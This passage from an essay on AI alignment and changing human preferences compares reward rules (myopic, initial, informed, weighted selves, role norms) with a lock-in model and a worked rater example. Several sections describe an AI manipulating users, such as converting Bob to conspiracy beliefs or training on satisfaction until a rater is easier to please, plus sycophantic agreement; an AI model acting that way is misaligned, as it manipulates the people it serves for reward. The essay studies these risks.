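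This example also shows that maximising satisfaction over time isn't the same as respecting current preferences. Real-time reward adds up scores from different versions of a person, so one version's pleasure can outweigh another's objections. Someone who only wants the AI to do what people prefer now should favour something closer to myopic reward.

A short-sighted system can favor clickbait, which scores well at the moment of clicking even if it destroys the reader's trust. A system can also be less short-sighted than it looks. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by its predicted effect on how long the viewer would keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeatedly retraining a system like this on its own results would, under ideal conditions, produce the same policy as a system that planned ahead.

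### Holding to earlier or stable preferences

Alice meant her first instruction to apply exactly when she would want to cancel it, so holding to it protects her from impulse. People are likewise protected from manipulation if a reward model holds to the preferences they had before the AI influenced them. Holding to stable preferences also keeps the model from learning from errors in their later judgments.

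Lock-in is the main objection, and Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, examine how it could slow a whole society. Each simulated user has values $V$, and an assistant has a model $M$ of those values. Social conditions favour certain values $E$, which change over time. For one user,

$$\dot V = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda(V - M)$$

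The dots mean rates of change. Users learn from their surroundings at rate $w$, while the assistant pulls them back towards its model of them with strength $\alpha$. The assistant updates that model at rate $\lambda$. If $E$ moves at a steady speed $v$, the user ends up behind it by

$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

With the paper's default rates ($w = 0.05$, $\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$), a user is 20 steps behind without the assistant's pull and 40 steps behind with it. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 cuts the lag with the pull to 24 steps. In what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap, the user may not notice the lag because the assistant still matches their outdated values.

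After a sudden change, their simulations show strongly influenced users stuck with old values. In the equations above, users always catch up eventually if conditions then stay constant, but the assistant delays them. They close half the gap in about 14 steps without the assistant, 25 with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 80 with $\alpha = 0.5$. The delay could still do damage if conditions keep changing. It could also spread to institutions. If these adapt to people's values as fast as people learn from their surroundings, the same equations imply that, without the assistant's pull, society changes at half the speed of the outside forces driving it, and at a third of their speed with $\alpha = \lambda$.

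The model assumes that people's values should move towards $E$ and that a strongly aligned assistant pulls people towards their past, so strong alignment is almost bound to have a drawback. In the model, the assistant also never misreads anyone's values, which removes the main reason for updating slowly. The result therefore doesn't show that reward models should follow every change. Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the assistant's pull whenever a user's values are far from $E$, though they acknowledge that resisting social pressure is sometimes a moral duty. Someone would have to decide what $E$ is, and the rule would treat a dissident the same as a person stuck in the past.

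Holding to a rater's earlier preference is also different from holding to a stable one. If a rater changes their answer and then gives the new one in every wave for two years, the new preference is the stable one. A reward model that waits for a preference to persist would eventually follow it, but one that holds to the first answer never would.

### What people would want if they knew more

Perhaps a reward model should learn the preference a person would have with better information, rather than their old preference or their new one. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) regard this as a partial solution. It works well when a change comes from learning. If a rater stops choosing confident medical answers after finding out that many were wrong, the later choices are better evidence of what they wanted all along. The discovered preference hypothesis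 applies the same idea to tastes.

It doesn't help when the values themselves change. Someone who takes up an art to appreciate it, or adopts a new way of life, may come to care about different things without having been mistaken before. Preferences can also adapt to bad circumstances. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that these circumstances may be oppressive or addictive, and cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who argued that people come to want what is available to them.

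The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change people in ways they can't understand beforehand, so no briefing could tell a person what it will be like to have the new values. Informed preferences are also hard to observe. Developers can show raters the facts and give them time to think, but they can't make anyone fully informed, calm and impartial. Inferring informed preferences from ordinary choices requires assumptions about people's mistakes, and the choices alone can't confirm those assumptions.

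### Weighing past, present and future selves

Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, proposes a compromise. As Tomašev and colleagues summarise it, a person should choose according to a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and expected future selves. In symbols, if self $j$ gives option $a$ a value of $u_j(a)$ and has weight $w_j$, the person should maximise

$$U(a) = \sum_j w_j\, u_j(a)$$

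This explains what is wrong with several simpler rules. Initial reward gives all the weight to a person's first self, and an assistant that learns only from old data ignores their future selves. The proposal also fits the common belief that we owe something to our past promises and our future selves.

However, the theory doesn't supply the weights, and there are other ways to combine selves than adding their scores. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) treats a person at each time as a separate individual and multiplies the scores. If one option gives two selves 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each, adding favours the first option by 10 to 8, but multiplying favours the second by 16 to 9. The paper uses this method for groups, such as friends choosing restaurants, but it applies equally to one person's selves.

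Either method needs some way to compare scores between selves, and reward models don't provide one. In a Bradley–Terry model, a gap in scores reflects how consistently a rater chooses. If practice makes a rater more careful, the later gaps grow even if the rater cares no more than before, and the later self would gain influence just for making fewer mistakes. In Bob's case, the AI's choice also determines which future self will exist to be counted, so giving weight to future selves could bring back the incentive to create ones that are easy to please.

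Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question the idea that a person is a series of selves. People make plans, keep promises and regret things as a single person, and a model of bargaining between selves at different moments leaves that out. Parfit's poet is a hard case for this reason. Counting his months of misery ignores what the ambition meant in his life, but serving the ambition regardless is cruel.

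### Replacing preferences with norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. We expect a good human assistant to be honest, pay attention to what the employer asks for, and take some care for their long-term interests, rather than simply maximise their satisfaction now or later. An AI assistant held to such standards shouldn't convert Bob, whatever he would say afterwards.

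Raters' labels may be closer to judgements against a standard than the word "preference" suggests. When developers ask which response follows the instructions better, they are asking raters to judge quality on one task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a reward model built from such judgements can be adequate for that task but can't represent what is good for a person across their life. If a rater's answer changes, the relevant question is then whether they now apply the standard better or worse.

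Norms are difficult to rely on because people disagree about them and they change too. Some developers may write standards that suit their business, and a majority may impose its own manners on everyone else. Role norms also leave many choices open. Nearly everyone agrees that an assistant shouldn't lie, but people disagree about how friendly it should be. Norms seem best suited to limiting what an AI may do to please or change people, with preferences guiding its behavior within those limits.

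### Following only legitimate change

Keswani and colleagues suggest that AI systems should follow legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, such as those that come from experience and reflection, and ignore changes caused by tiredness or inattention. Giving more weight to recent labels would help a reward model follow legitimate changes, and training methods that tolerate noisy labels would help it ignore the others. They argue that people will lose trust in an AI that misses a legitimate change.

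The proposal is hard to apply, though few would reject it, since hardly anyone wants a reward model to learn from fatigue. In the kidney study, Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell whether people's choices changed because they were tired or because their views had become clearer. They conclude that researchers can't determine from repeated choices alone why an individual changed, and they recommend asking people for their reasons. Reasons would help, but the choice-blindness experiment showed that raters can give fluent reasons for choices they never made.

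Better panels could answer some of the factual questions, and random assignment can show whether an AI caused a change on average. But an AI that changes people hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. Teachers and therapists change people, and an AI tutor that didn't change its students at all would be useless.

Later waves of data can show whether a change lasted, but that doesn't settle whether a reward model should follow it. An addiction can last for decades, while a hurried rater's genuine wish for a short answer can pass within hours.

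Researchers can also ask people whether they endorse the change, but approval afterwards may be a product of the influence. Bob, for example, approves once he is a conspiracy theorist. Approval beforehand is no better a test, since Diana objects to the nudge she later welcomes. There is little to worry about when people approve both before and after, but when they object beforehand and approve afterwards, the panel data record the disagreement accurately without resolving it.

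A more searching test is to tell people how the AI changed them and ask whether they still approve. If they don't, that is a good reason for suspicion, but continued approval is weaker evidence that the influence was acceptable, because successful manipulation might also affect how people react to learning about it. Researchers could also ask people in advance which kinds of influence they would accept. A rater might welcome an AI that teaches them to spot errors, but not one that makes them lonelier when it's switched off. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't represent such preferences directly, because its reward functions score what happens, not how the person's standards change.

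Someone has to decide what makes a change in values legitimate before any of this evidence can help judge one. If the standard is that deception makes a change illegitimate, or that consent makes it acceptable, a panel can then show whether there was deception or consent.

### A rater who goes off warm answers

Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of answers in March. The answers in each pair have the same content, but one is warm and the other plain. The rater picks the warm one 73 times. A month later, on 100 similar pairs, they pick the warm one 38 times. The fitted reward gap in favour of warmth falls from 1 to −0.5. A reward model fitted to all 200 labels together would have a gap of 0.2, so it would still slightly favour warm answers, which the rater no longer prefers.

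| Position | What the reward model should favour |
|---|---|
| Follow current preferences | Plain |
| Hold to the earliest preference | Warm |
| Hold to stable preferences | Undecided until later waves |
| Use informed preferences | Whichever the rater picks after using both and learning how they differ in practice |
| Weigh the two selves | Warm if the March self gets more than a third of the weight, otherwise plain |
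| Follow role norms | Either, within limits such as honesty |

The one-third threshold comes from setting $w \times 1 - (1-w) \times 0.5$ to zero, and it assumes that a gap of 1 means the same in both months.

Those who want to follow only legitimate change need to know what happened in between, because four different histories could produce the same 200 labels. The novelty of a warm AI may have worn off, as it seems to for many people. The rater may have noticed that friendly answers tended to gloss over problems. The vendor may have issued guidelines that mark down chattiness. Or developers may have trained the AI on the rater's satisfaction over many weeks, making it so cloying that the rater gave up on warmth and was easier to please from then on.

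Further research could distinguish between these explanations. If warmth regains its appeal after a few weeks without the AI, the first becomes more likely. Showing raters warm answers that openly discuss problems would test the second, and withdrawing the guidelines for some raters would test the third. Comparing raters randomly assigned to different versions of the AI would test the fourth. But even clear evidence that the novelty wore off would leave a question of values, because philosophers and economists disagree about whether tiring of something is a change in preference.

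The dispute matters little for this rater, because a slightly too plain answer does little harm and the rater can ask for a warmer one. It seems reasonable to follow the new preference and keep some warm answers in the comparisons in case the old preference returns. If the vendor's guidelines caused the change, that would be a reason to give the April labels less weight for users who never saw the guidelines. If the AI had pushed the rater into the change, correcting the labels would not remove the cause, so the developers should stop rewarding the AI for its effect on later ratings.

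A reward model should be more cautious about following a rater who has come to prefer answers that always agree with them. That preference might be just as current and lasting, and the rater might warmly endorse it. But constant agreement can lead people into bad decisions and makes them less likely to notice their mistakes. In this case, the norms of a good assistant should limit how far the reward model follows the rater.
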